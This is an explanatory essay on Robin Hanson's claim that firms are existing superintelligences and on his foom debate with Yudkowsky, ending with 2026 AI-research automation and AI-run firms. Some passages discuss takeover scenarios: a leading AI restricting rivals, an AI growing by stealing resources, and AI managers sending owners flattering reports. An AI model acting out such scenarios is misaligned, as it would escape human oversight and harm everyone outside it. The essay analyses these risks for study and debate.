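# Robin Hanson on firms and the economy as existing superintelligences

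## What does Hanson mean by calling organizations superintelligent, and are they?

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University. Before becoming an economist, he spent nine years as an artificial intelligence researcher. He writes the blog Overcoming Bias, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. An em is software that copies how a particular human brain works, and its owners can duplicate it and speed it up.

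Hanson is known in AI mostly for arguing that what he calls a local explosion, or "foom," is very unlikely. In this scenario, one AI project grows within weeks or less from a tiny share of the world's resources to more power than everyone else combined. Many people who fear AI expect some version of this. Hanson debated the question at length with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2008, and LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* summarizes the exchange.

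Part of Hanson's case is a comparison with organizations, which people already live among and which do things that no single mind could do. An organization is a group of people, with their tools and software, who coordinate to act together, such as a firm or a government. A superintelligence, in the usual sense, is a system that does far better than any individual human at nearly all mental tasks. If firms and governments fit that definition, humanity has centuries of experience living with superintelligences, but that experience is much weaker evidence about AI if they fit only a looser version of it.

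### What Hanson has claimed

In a 2014 post about *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hanson defined intelligence as "an ability to do mental/calculation tasks, averaged over many tasks". This definition doesn't require a brain or a single mind, so it can apply to organizations. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with the writer Richard Hanania, Hanson said that Walmart is intelligent because its many employees let it do many kinds of tasks, and that the United States is "even smarter". He called any ordinary corporation "a superintelligence of sorts".

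The best-known version of the remark is in Hanson's post *AI Risk, Again* (2023), where he writes, in an argument about how people keep organizations under control, that "compared to individual humans, large orgs are in effect 'super-intelligences'". He hedges the claim with "in effect", with the quotation marks, and by comparing organizations only to individual humans. Hanson explained the word to Hanania as "much more capable than any individual human", which is weaker than the usual sense because something can be much more capable overall and still be mediocre at many tasks.

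Hanson and his critics can both be right, because a firm can be superintelligent by his measure but not by the usual definition. Suppose there are 100 mental tasks, and the most able person alive scores 1 on each. A firm that scores 50 on sixty of them and 1 on the other forty averages about 30. By Hanson's measure it is thirty times as intelligent as the person, but it fails the usual definition because it is no better than the person on forty of the tasks. The average also depends on how tasks are weighted. In the 2014 post, Hanson weights them by economic value, which favors firms because they exist to do the tasks people pay for.

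His definition also makes superintelligence sound less impressive. Hanson pointed out to Hanania that people normally rate firms and countries by wealth, not intelligence. He doesn't object to "intelligent" if it is only another name for general capacity, but then a firm has no separate quality called intelligence that it can increase. Walmart cannot become smarter just by wishing to, any more than it can become richer that way. The comparison makes corporations sound more impressive too, but that matters less to his argument.

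Hanson's claim covers firms and perhaps nations. Extending it to the whole economy is a fair inference, but he doesn't draw it himself in the sources discussed here. By his definition, the world economy ought to score higher than anything else, since it does every paid mental task there is. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, describes the world economy as a system of systems, with so many interacting parts that it should improve more smoothly than any of them. A passage from *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, groups brains with ecosystems, cities and economies as very complex systems where architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail. Neither text calls the economy a superintelligence. When Hanania suggested that markets are superintelligent too, though without goals, Hanson responded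 only to the point about goals.

Other people put the idea more boldly. Benkard, a blogger who rejects the argument, attributes to Hanson the view that corporations are "self-optimizing superhuman intelligences" that have not destroyed the world so far. This is close to Hanson's view, but he adds that corporations improve themselves slowly, which is a major part of his argument. The economist Glen Weyl applies the idea most broadly. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he sees superintelligence "already all around us", in democracies, religions and cultures as well as corporations.

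### A firm that builds airliners

No individual knows enough aerodynamics, structural engineering, engine design and avionics to produce a competitive passenger jet, and the calculations would take one person more than a lifetime. A company that builds jets has hundreds of engineers who look for each other's mistakes, and it can negotiate with airlines on several continents in the same afternoon. It also retains the knowledge of why a bracket has an odd shape after the person who designed it has retired. Yudkowsky concedes all this in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, where he says that Boeing's best airliner would be far superior to the best that one Boeing engineer could design.

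At some other tasks, the same company does only about as well as one person or a few people. Without a computer, it would play Go against the world champion about as well as the best player on its staff. If it had ten seconds to answer a hard new question, its answer would be as good as that of whoever picked up the phone. If its next airliner needed one idea that made the current wing obsolete, somebody at the company would have to come up with it. And a handful of executives decide, sometimes badly, whether to launch a new model or stretch an old one, while the rest of the staff take no part.

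Yudkowsky argues that corporations are strongly superhuman at work that can be divided among many people, and that at other work they range from below the human level to about the level of a very good human. He thinks corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. His evidence is thin, consisting of general observation of companies and one chess match, in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of players from all over the world who cooperated over the internet. The match shows that numbers alone did not beat one great player, but it is weaker evidence about a firm that can choose its experts, train them and pay them for years.

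Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence that help to sort these cases, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at problems that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can perform intellectual feats that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can perform feats that other animals cannot.

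The airliner firm is strong collectively, but not in speed or quality. An article on AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, makes the same claim about corporations in general. It argues that they lack speed superintelligence because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. On quality, it supposes that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity from scratch would probably fail where Einstein succeeded.

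### What more people add

Psychologists have been testing how much better groups perform than their members for a century. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects some of their results, and groups mostly do better. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems far more often than individuals did. Part of the reason seems to be that group members caught each other's errors. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Gordon found in 1924 that the average of many people's guesses at a weight beat individual guesses, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones.

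There are exceptions. In Taylor and Faust's (1952) version of twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. In Thorndike's 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but worse at making them, as one would expect if solving can be split into parts and composing can't. A 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues complicates the idea that a group is only as good as its best member. They found that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and that this had more to do with how well members coordinated than with the intelligence of the smartest member.

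This evidence gives Hanson some support, but it comes mostly from small groups doing short tasks. AI Impacts says the comparison is between individuals and groups of similar average intelligence, and outperforming a typical member is easier than outperforming the best person alive. AI Impacts leaves open whether there are tasks on which even a very large organization cannot greatly outperform one person.

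Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that organizations surpass their members in some ways but not others. He distinguishes the ways people can pool their abilities, the first of which is specialization. A team of an engine designer, an aerodynamicist and an avionics expert is competent over a range that no individual could cover, but in each specialty it is only as good as its specialist.

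An organization can also have everyone propose an idea and keep the best. Miles models this with a toy simulation in which people's ideas are independent and their quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of two ideas then averages about 111, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. (Miles gives lower figures in the video, about 107, 125 and 135, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 11. The curve of best idea against group size has the same shape.) Increasing the group tenfold, from a hundred people to a thousand, adds about 15 points. For seven billion people, a case Miles leaves to his viewers, the average is a little under 230.

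Miles says that a thousand people who pool ideas like this are much more capable than an ordinary individual. He argues that real firms do worse than the model because colleagues tend to think alike and because somebody has to recognize the best idea. His example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it did much to win AlphaGo the game. A committee of human Go players would have rejected it even if one of them had proposed it. When good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, a group's choices are limited by the judgment of the people in charge.

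Firms are also limited in speed. Miles borrows two terms from computer networks: throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, and latency, the delay before any one piece of work comes out. Mailing a disk full of data has high throughput but also very high latency, and firms are similar. They get through enormous amounts of thinking, but they can't react faster than the people inside them, and they usually react much more slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives an example of how they cope. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can step in at once, but the company did its own thinking months or years earlier, when it worked out its procedures and put somebody by the door.

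The need to coordinate people also reduces the gains from adding more of them. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees rises. Cities, however, become more productive per person as they grow. Profit is a crude measure of intelligence, but the contrast fits Hanson's view rather well, since cities are not centrally managed. One reader of the AISafety.info article argued that a sufficiently clever arrangement of human-level minds could in effect work as one deeper or faster mind. That may be possible, but the comment gives no example of an organization that has done it.

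### Whether the computers count

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, objected that companies are not superhuman across the board. He defined a superhuman intelligence as an agent at least as good as humans at nearly every skill they use to reach their goals, from proving theorems to social manipulation and composing music. A company may beat the median human at digging oil wells, but one that beat the median human at everything would be unusual. He added that the brains inside an organization have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

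A contributor to the forum LessWrong who posts as sbenthall had two answers. The first was that only the skills relevant to an entity's goals should count, so an oil company's inability to write symphonies doesn't matter. This standard is too weak, because a chess program, whose only goal is chess, would count as fully intelligent. The second, much better answer was that an organization includes its information technology, and many firms already have the warehouse. They buy computing power, run analytic software, and pay for AI research or do it themselves.

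Miles deliberately assumed firms without AI, because otherwise the comparison becomes circular. But his argument depends heavily on that assumption. He says a corporation playing Go would never make move 37, but a corporation did make it, using AlphaGo, which belonged to Google's subsidiary DeepMind. Once the software counts as part of the firm, the firm's insight and reaction time can improve as far as the software allows, and the claim that some organizations are superintelligent becomes more accurate every year.

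Hanson's remark was meant to make superintelligence familiar by pointing to organizations, which people have managed for generations. In those organizations, humans did the thinking at human speed. Firms that owe their superhuman abilities to machines are newer and have a much shorter record, so counting them as superintelligent supports his claim but does less to make superintelligence familiar.

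### Better than whom?

Yudkowsky's page also applies a stricter test, which he calls efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can never find a better way to achieve the agent's goals than the one it takes. A modern chess program passes this test against an ordinary player, who should assume that any apparent blunder by the program is their own misjudgment. Corporations regularly fail it. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey concludes that corporations are not superintelligences, because a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that traders had long known to be a mistake.

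The reply to that comment is that efficiency is relative. No corporation is efficient relative to the market, which draws on far more minds than any one company has. That doesn't rule out an institution becoming efficient relative to the person or small group trying to keep it in check.

Bostrom's definition also relies on a comparison. It describes a collective superintelligence, as quoted on the EA Forum, as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Firms, governments and scientific communities are themselves current cognitive systems, so a present-day organization can qualify only if it vastly outperforms all the others. Bostrom ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century and allows that today's humanity might seem nearly superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

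Some of his readers found this strange. If a certain level of ability makes an AI momentous, an organization at that level ought to be momentous too. One of them answered that Walmart and South Korea have more general abilities and more power to achieve their goals than any living human, but neither is about to become unbeatable.

A big firm outperforms a single person at most of the work that people pay for, so Hanson's remark is true in the sense he gave it. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky need a different comparison, because the AI they fear would outdo the rest of the world combined, and no firm comes close to that. Hanson knows this. He told Hanania that corporations are already smarter than people and already improve themselves, so anyone who predicts a local explosion still has to explain why one system would improve so much faster than all the others like it.

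## Why does Hanson doubt that one AI project could outgrow the world economy?

Hanson expects that machines will one day do nearly every mental task better than people, and that the economy will then grow much faster. But he doubts that one project would reach that point far ahead of everyone else. He gave his reasons in "I Still Don't Get Foom", his 2014 post about Bostrom's book. *Our Future*, an online collection of his writing, reprints the post.

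Hanson thinks brains and programs do mental tasks by combining modules, each good at a particular thing. A system that performs well across many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a system that innovates far better than the rest of the world needs thousands of better ones. People improve modules slowly. Software that works in one setting often breaks in another, and much of the work is writing slightly different versions for slightly different uses. That is too much for one small team, so the improvements have to come from a great many builders and users.

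A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it. The income funds the team's next project, and other people can build on the result. A team that keeps its discovery secret gives up that income. So when better software makes it easier to write better software, the team's rivals speed up too. If they speed up nearly as much, the team can't pull away from them. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and most of Yudkowsky's replies challenge it.

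Hanson illustrates his doubt with an imagined person in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself, then stands in the town square waving it about and ordering everyone to bow. Real industry took thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places. Hanson thinks superintelligence will also take many inventions and be spread over many places.

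In "Is The City-ularity Near?" (2010) he had made a similar point about New York. By the estimate he used, the land in and around the city was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people there had organized themselves, yet nobody deeply understands why the arrangement works. Hanson imagines theorists who discover the deep mathematics of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because good cities come from getting lots of details right, and he thinks minds do too. But cities are much harder to replace than software, since AI developers can train a new model from scratch and copy it onto as many machines as they can afford.

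*The Age of Em* has the most condensed version of the argument. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson says the local explosion reminds him of a comic-book plot about a super-villain, and lists fifteen reasons to doubt it. Some are about AI. He says that high-level architecture made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, and that better algorithms seem to follow cheaper hardware. Others are about research in general. Most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, he says, most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and society may underfund research but not vastly. If he is right, the rest of the world hasn't missed enormous gains that a small team could find. One commenter complained that the studies Hanson cites are much weaker than his flat assertions. Muehlhauser agreed, though he ranks Hanson among the best-informed critics of the scenario.

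### UberTool and Engelbart

At the start of the 2008 debate, Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them repeatedly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main gains to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

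The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange, including these opening posts, as a book in 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson grants that tools can improve one another quickly under the right conditions, but he says these bursts of improvement usually end soon. He counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the order of the invention of animal or human brains, and that farming was too low a standard.

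The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for thinking, including better tools for making tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such a useful technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that the team would have done much better even if it could have seen modern software, because most tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community.

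In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that the mouse made people more productive but didn't make them much better at producing further gains. To see why this matters, suppose each unit of improvement leads to k units of further improvement. If k is 1/2, the total gain is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2. The total is 1/(1 − k) for any k below 1, and it grows without limit once k reaches 1.

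Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's k was tiny. Cutting and pasting saves a writer some labor, but it doesn't supply the ideas. Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders for nearly all its technology. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive increases that progress by only half a percent.

Hanson could accept almost all of this. Both men thought that Engelbart's team couldn't replace the work of the outside world, but they disagreed about whether an AI could.

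### What widens a lead

Hanson also listed fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor in a market gets ahead of the others. He called them "friendliness factors" because people have more reason to worry about a competitor's intentions if it might dominate everyone else.

Leads tend to be larger when competitors start with very unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when whoever comes first can easily take something valuable and defend it. They are also larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson calls lumpy design, or when legal barriers keep competitors from sharing information. Leads shrink when firms need inputs from each other, or when information leaks out and common standards make it easy to use. Antitrust action can also narrow them. Adding competitors reduces the winner's lead over the runner-up but increases its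 lead over the average.

Hanson thinks the gains from innovation have leaked more to others over time. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form of life, while the gains from farming and industry were spread much less unequally. He argues in "A History Of Foom" (2013) that better sharing of innovations caused the past accelerations in growth. Early humans could copy each other's behavior, farmers could move seeds and animals along trade routes, and in the industrial era networks of specialists passed on what worked. If the next acceleration has a similar cause, a project that shares nothing seems unlikely to start it.

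Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood it, and he didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

### How fast would it have to grow?

The numbers here are an illustration, and neither man offered them as a forecast. Let r be the project's capability divided by that of the rest of the world, and let g_project and g_world be their growth rates. Then, after time t,

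r(t) = r(0) · exp[(g_project − g_world)t]

A project that starts at one millionth the size of the world economy needs about 20 doublings relative to it to catch up, since 2 to the 20th power is a little over a million. To do that in ten weeks, it has to double every 3.5 days. Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years, so the world economy would grow by less than 1% in those ten weeks, and the project would have to grow more than 1,500 times as fast.

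Spillovers narrow the gap between the project's growth rate and the world's. If the rest of the world gets a share s of the project's extra growth rate, the project takes 10/(1 − s) weeks to catch up, which is 20 weeks if half the benefit spills over and 100 weeks if 90% does. In the 90% case, however, the world economy is itself doubling about every four days, so the explosive growth would no longer be local to the project.

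Rivals may also get everything the leader has, only later. If they are always a week behind, the size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast everyone is improving. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1% ahead. If it doubles every 3.5 days, the leader is four times as capable as its rivals, and if it doubles every eight hours, about two million times as capable.

Yudkowsky's reply is strongest here. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he describes a leader whose abilities jump late in the process, so that a seven-day lead is enough for it to shut down or restrict its competitors. His most extreme case, which he doesn't find plausible, is a simple trick that delivers superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. No rival is likely to find the trick in those five seconds, and the finder has no reason to sell it.

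Hanson's argument relies on innovations having time to spread, so it works well against an explosion that takes years but much less well against one that takes days. Ruling out the fast kind requires a separate reason to expect gradual progress, and Hanson offers his thousands of modules as that reason. He also includes theft in his description of a local explosion. An AI that grew by stealing resources wouldn't need customers, but it would have to overcome everyone else's efforts to protect themselves.

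### Brains that didn't trade

Yudkowsky cites the human brain as a precedent for a local explosion. His post *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines an argument about early humans between two observers who have never seen intelligence. The skeptic expects chimpanzees to keep up with humans, because they share 95% of their genome with humans and ought to be nearly as good at trading ideas. The believer expects chimpanzees to fall behind but can't say exactly why.

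In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky explains that early humans kept pulling ahead because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. He contrasts this with China, which could easily import knowledge that others had already produced, and so was growing at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%.

That contrast also supports Hanson's view. A comment under the 2008 post points out that species boundaries blocked the transfer of genes, whereas human innovations have spread by imitation and communication, even across languages and cultures. Anyone who expects a local explosion has to explain what would stop AI innovations from spreading in the same way. Vinding (2020) raises a different objection in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, arguing that humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both, a step that nobody can repeat.

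Yudkowsky also has an answer that doesn't depend on secrecy. AI systems might trade improvements freely with each other and still leave people out, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. He compares people to a country that can stay poor indefinitely because its laws keep out foreign capital. This is a serious problem for anyone who finds Hanson's argument reassuring, because even if no AI project ever outgrows the world economy, the human part of that economy could still fall further and further behind.

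An AI could also create a feedback loop by using each improvement at once to look for the next one, whereas natural selection couldn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to design the next species. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI's feedback loop would take off somewhere between an improved optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and a sped-up version of the mathematician John von Neumann.

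He did concede to Hanson that he took the idea of many AIs growing together more seriously, because open-source chess programs had improved faster when their developers shared algorithms.

### Whose predictions were better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about 15 years after the debate began, scores predictions that the two men made between 2008 and 2013. It covers only questions on which strong evidence had come in, and compares how much recent history would have surprised a believer in Hanson and a believer in Yudkowsky.

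| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or ems? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, but a small point |
| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
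| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Much less than it needs the right architecture | Yes | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes, about ten or fewer | No, from many small ones | Leans to Hanson |

Overall, Hanson did a little better according to the retrospective, though the result could be anything from a tie to a clear win for him. The item on computing power counts for a lot in that verdict. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. But the deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that used graphics chips to train a much larger network than had been practical before, and later progress took far more hardware.

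Some readers disagreed with the scoring. One said the point about sharing should go to Yudkowsky because two language models can't exchange their internal representations. Another said that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which would be very surprising if Hanson were right. The same reader credited Yudkowsky for short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson for the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

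General architectures are a problem for Hanson's account of modules. A language model learns a wide range of tasks with one fairly simple design, without anyone writing thousands of separate pieces of software. Yudkowsky has since said that he was closer to predicting this than Hanson was, though the retrospective found no clear prediction of it in the debate. But these models learned from a large share of everything people have written, on very expensive hardware, which seems closer to Hanson's view than to a sudden breakthrough by a small team.

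Reductions in the computation needed to train AI could support either Hanson or Yudkowsky. One commenter argued that when a new model matches one ten times its size with a tenth of the training computation, the improvement comes from better algorithms, which favors Yudkowsky. But rivals can use those algorithms too, if they learn of them.

### AI research by AI in 2026

In "Foom Update" (2022), Hanson noted that AI systems then had done basically no self-improvement, and that the best ones weren't much better than the second and third best. The first observation is out of date. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company's researchers now use AI agents throughout the day. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the humans.

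OpenAI published newer estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

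The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side is that OpenAI's agents do part of the technical work of building their successors, whereas Engelbart's tools saved his team some labor. Hanson wrote in 2017 that, without ems, advanced AI was several centuries away, and that estimate now looks far too long.

Agents still can't complete the loop on their own. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In the September report, OpenAI says that a failure at any stage can hold up the whole process, and that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Suppose agents did 90% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The project would go ten times as fast, far short of the 1,500 times in the earlier example. If agents took over the last tenth as well,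 that limit would disappear. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A local explosion depends on whether one laboratory speeds up more than its rivals, and OpenAI measured only itself. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI made no controlled comparison with competitors and that OpenAI's computing power had also grown. It adds that laboratories can use their best models internally before anyone else gets them. The size of that advantage depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles once a year, a three-month head start makes a laboratory about 19% more capable than its rivals. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same head start makes it about 90 times as capable.

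Money can also widen the lead. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, which poorer competitors would struggle to match. Hanson includes unequal resources like these in his list of factors. But needing so much money also gives a laboratory a strong reason to sell its models, which its rivals can then use.

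OpenAI has even limited the use of a model in some of its own research. In August it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it required staff to run the model in more secure environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models' computing use in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59%, and other models made up for about 85% of the drop. Powerful systems that outsiders can't use or copy fit Yudkowsky's picture of a local explosion, but here the secure environment also slowed the company's work on Astra.

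## What would AI organized like a firm look like?

A project that outgrew the rest of the world would also have to manage far more parts than any company or government does today. *The Age of Em* is Hanson's most detailed account of how machines might staff an organization. Its workers are ems, which employers can copy, and much of the book is about how that changes ordinary firms.

### Firms that copy their staff

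In the book, an employer who needs ten thousand accountants can train one em and copy it. Since copies are cheap, employers can hire only the very best, and Hanson expects most ems to descend from perhaps a few hundred people. All the copies of one person form a clan. They compete for work with each other and with other clans, which pushes wages down to about what it costs to run an em.

Copying saves a firm a lot on training. A human firm pays to train every new hire and loses the benefit when that person leaves, while an em firm can pay to train one em and then copy it. It can also copy an entire team that works well together, including its habits and friendships. For a job that takes a few hours, it can use what Hanson calls a spur, a copy that does the job and then ends or retires.

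Trust is also easier, because an employer who has already hired a thousand copies of someone knows a good deal about the next one, and a clan with a reputation to protect has reason to keep its members honest. In "Em Redistribution" (2015, reprinted in *Our Future*), Hanson says clan members will be closer and more alike than human siblings, and each clan will mostly decide for itself how to handle inequality among its members. Managers can run faster than the people they supervise, so each manager has time to supervise more of them.

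But copies start to diverge as soon as they split. They may differ in wealth, speed and lifespan, and each split requires a decision about who gets which part of the original's money and friends. Ems also can't merge their memories, so two copies who have spent a year in different departments have to talk to share what they learned, as people do. Distance also slows communication. To an em that runs a thousand times as fast as a human, a delay of a tenth of a second feels like 100 seconds. This is one reason Hanson's ems crowd into a few dense cities, where their employers compete.

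### What carries over to other AI

Hanson's forecast about who will be in charge depends on emulated brains, as clans and human friendships do. In "How Does Brain Code Differ?" he argues that evolution had very little room in the skull and kept reworking the same circuits, which left brains well integrated but hard to take apart. Programmers have plenty of memory, so they tend to write new modules from scratch. Hanson concludes that brains will suit the top levels of organizations, where most decisions affect each other, and ordinary software will suit the narrow tasks lower down.

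In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson turns from ems to a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. One service might interpret requests and another might test software. Learning how to do a task would be a separate service from doing it. A service with such a narrow job poses little danger of taking over the world to complete it.

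Drexler's critics think the work won't divide so neatly among services. Rohin Shah pointed out that deep learning systems that learn a whole job usually beat more structured systems. He therefore expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could make one. Another critic expected services to merge if they need similar faculties. Peter McCluskey gave the example of curing cancer, where having people check every subtask might delay the cure by hours or months compared with a unified agent.

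Hanson draws on what economists know about why firms make some things and buy others. A firm does better to make something itself when the work must be closely coordinated with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller suppliers tend to be more efficient, and he says this is why most scholars don't share Marx's expectation that unregulated firms would become huge. He adds that even the best machine learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure and that much larger ones would need more.

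Each side was partly right. A single model now does many of the jobs that Drexler treated as separate services. But to go beyond what one model can do alone, developers give roles to many copies and set up records and checks between them, much as Hanson would expect. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

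### Why size costs more

Coordination costs are the time, information and effort that an organization loses in getting its parts to work toward one end. Some of the loss comes from delay and misunderstanding, and some from the principal–agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. In "An Outside View of AI Control" (2017), Hanson says that larger systems lose a larger percentage to the principal–agent problem, mostly through waste and cushy jobs, and he expects AI systems to have the same problem.

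In "AI Risk, Again", Hanson applied the point to the local explosion. A system that outgrew the world would have to be smarter than everyone else in nearly every important area and also manage its "now-enormous internal coordination problems" extremely well. Coordination gets harder as a group grows. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand form 499,500. Hierarchies make most of those conversations unnecessary, but information then has to pass through several people, and some of it gets lost.

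How much coordination costs would slow a project depends on how fast they rise. Hanson says that people can still get what they want from large organizations, and that total costs fall over time even as waste makes up a larger share of them. A project that wasted half its effort could still overtake everyone if it grew fast enough. Coordination problems would stop it only if waste grew about as fast as the project's other advantages, and Hanson does not estimate how fast waste would grow.

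### Copies that share one set of values

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a reason to think copies could avoid much of the waste. He describes "superorganisms," groups of related ems whose members would each accept deletion to further the group's aims.

A superorganism saves an em's state when the em is rested and at its best. Whenever a short task comes up, it runs a copy of that state and deletes the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times over on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group can also use saved states to secure loyalty. It tests one saved em exhaustively in staged situations, then makes any number of copies and deletes each one before experience can change its values. The members have no private careers to pursue and can cooperate where no court could enforce a contract.

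Competition would then favor superorganisms. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others. Shulman adds that a superorganism could profit from an improved em without relying on patents, because its members would not make too many copies of themselves. Fewer improvements would reach rivals, which also weakens Hanson's argument about spillovers.

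The scheme needs people who would accept deletion, but perhaps not many. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. A harder problem is that deleting a copy also deletes whatever it learned. Shulman proposes saving a new state after useful learning, but that state also contains the experience that might have changed the em's values. A superorganism becomes more like one of Hanson's clans as its members learn more on the job.

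Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, avoids this by imagining descendants of language models instead of ems. In his example, copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The copies review code, negotiate and answer customers, while a central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they all learn, either from summaries or through direct changes to its weights, the numbers that a model's training adjusts. An automated firm could also copy itself, which human firms can't do because their culture is in their people. Patel says the copies would have no principal–agent problem among themselves, though he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

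He also sees limits. The firm would still need profits and losses to test its plans, and it could lose touch with its market if it grew too large. Its AI managers would know nearly everything about it, while its shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. So the principal–agent problem would ease inside the firm but worsen between its managers and owners.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among many people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model how control changes when AI can gather and use that knowledge. For example, if only a branch manager knows which customers pay late, head office has to leave some decisions to that manager. If an AI system records the knowledge, head office can own it, and if AI can also process reports from every branch, head office can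 act on it. Both changes shift control toward the center, possibly long before anyone builds a fully automated firm. But a manager who wants the branch to look good can still send flattering reports.

### When bigger becomes better

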